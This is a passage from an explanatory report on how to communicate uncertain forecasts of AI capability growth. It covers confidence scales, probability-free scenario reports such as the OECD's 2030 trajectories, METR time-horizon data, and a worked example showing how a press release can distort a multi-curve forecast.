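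Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and to assign a likelihood to an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it. Tied growth curves rarely justify that much confidence about distant dates. Other options include giving a range with a confidence level or, when even that isn't justified, a plain description like "limited evidence, low agreement". Authors should also explain how they reached each judgement.

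The guidance suggests assessing a conclusion separately from the assumption behind it, which works well for tied forecasts. An analyst could report medium confidence in a date if growth stays exponential, and separately describe the evidence for continued exponential growth as limited.

The scales make it harder to confuse a 50% forecast with having no idea, but they lose detail. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, and there is evidence that people read such words differently depending on how serious the consequences would be. A date range labelled "low confidence" doesn't show whether the forecast dates are spread evenly across it or fall into two clusters. Agreement can also mislead, because five curves fitted to the same METR results may agree closely without being five independent pieces of evidence.

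### Scenarios without probabilities

Official reports on AI often describe several possible futures without giving their probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 are about as capable as in late 2025. If it continues, they can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they judged the future too uncertain, and they concluded that the evidence could not exclude any of the four scenarios.

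According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, this work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of AI risks. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach, with five scenarios grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off.

Scenarios keep very different futures under consideration and describe each in terms that a ministry can plan for. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts this way, comparing them to military contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on the probabilities.

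But some decisions depend on probabilities. In the laboratory example, the best choice changed when the weight on superexponential growth passed 15%, and readers can't tell from a list of scenarios whether the weight should be above or below that. They may also supply their own probabilities, by giving four scenarios 25% each or by treating the middle ones as the official forecast.

Scenarios also come with no rule for dropping one that has failed. In the OECD's slow scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026 is more than three working days, though only at a 50% success rate and on tasks with checkable answers. It is unclear whether this rules out the slow scenario, because the scenarios also cover robotics, social skills and much else. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would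 prompt a review, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. A report could likewise state in advance what result would count against each remaining forecast.

### A model statement

Here is how a ministry might report an invented forecast with three survivors:

> Three of five growth curves for the 50% time horizon on Task Suite 2 remain in the 90% model confidence set (MCS), based on data to 30 November 2026. Ministry analysts chose the curves before scoring their six-month forecasts of 14 releases by absolute error in doublings. The superexponential curve reaches a one-month horizon in October 2027 (95% interval July 2027 to March 2028, MCS p-value 0.46), the exponential curve in February 2028 (September 2027 to October 2028, 1.00), and the slowing curve in July 2033 (March 2030 to May 2041, 0.22). The tests eliminated linear growth (0.01) and a 40-hour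 plateau (0.03). The p-values are not probabilities that a curve is right. The analysts have not shown that the remaining curves are equally accurate, and all three may be wrong.

A press release might shorten this to "The best models predict that AI will do a month's work by October 2029."

October 2029 is the average of the three dates, but it lies outside all three intervals. A government that prepared for it would be about two years late if either of the faster curves were right, and almost four years early if the slowing curve were right. The short version also omits that the "best" models came from a list of five and had only 14 outcomes to predict. The phrase "do a month's work" is misleading because AI systems with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in the test.
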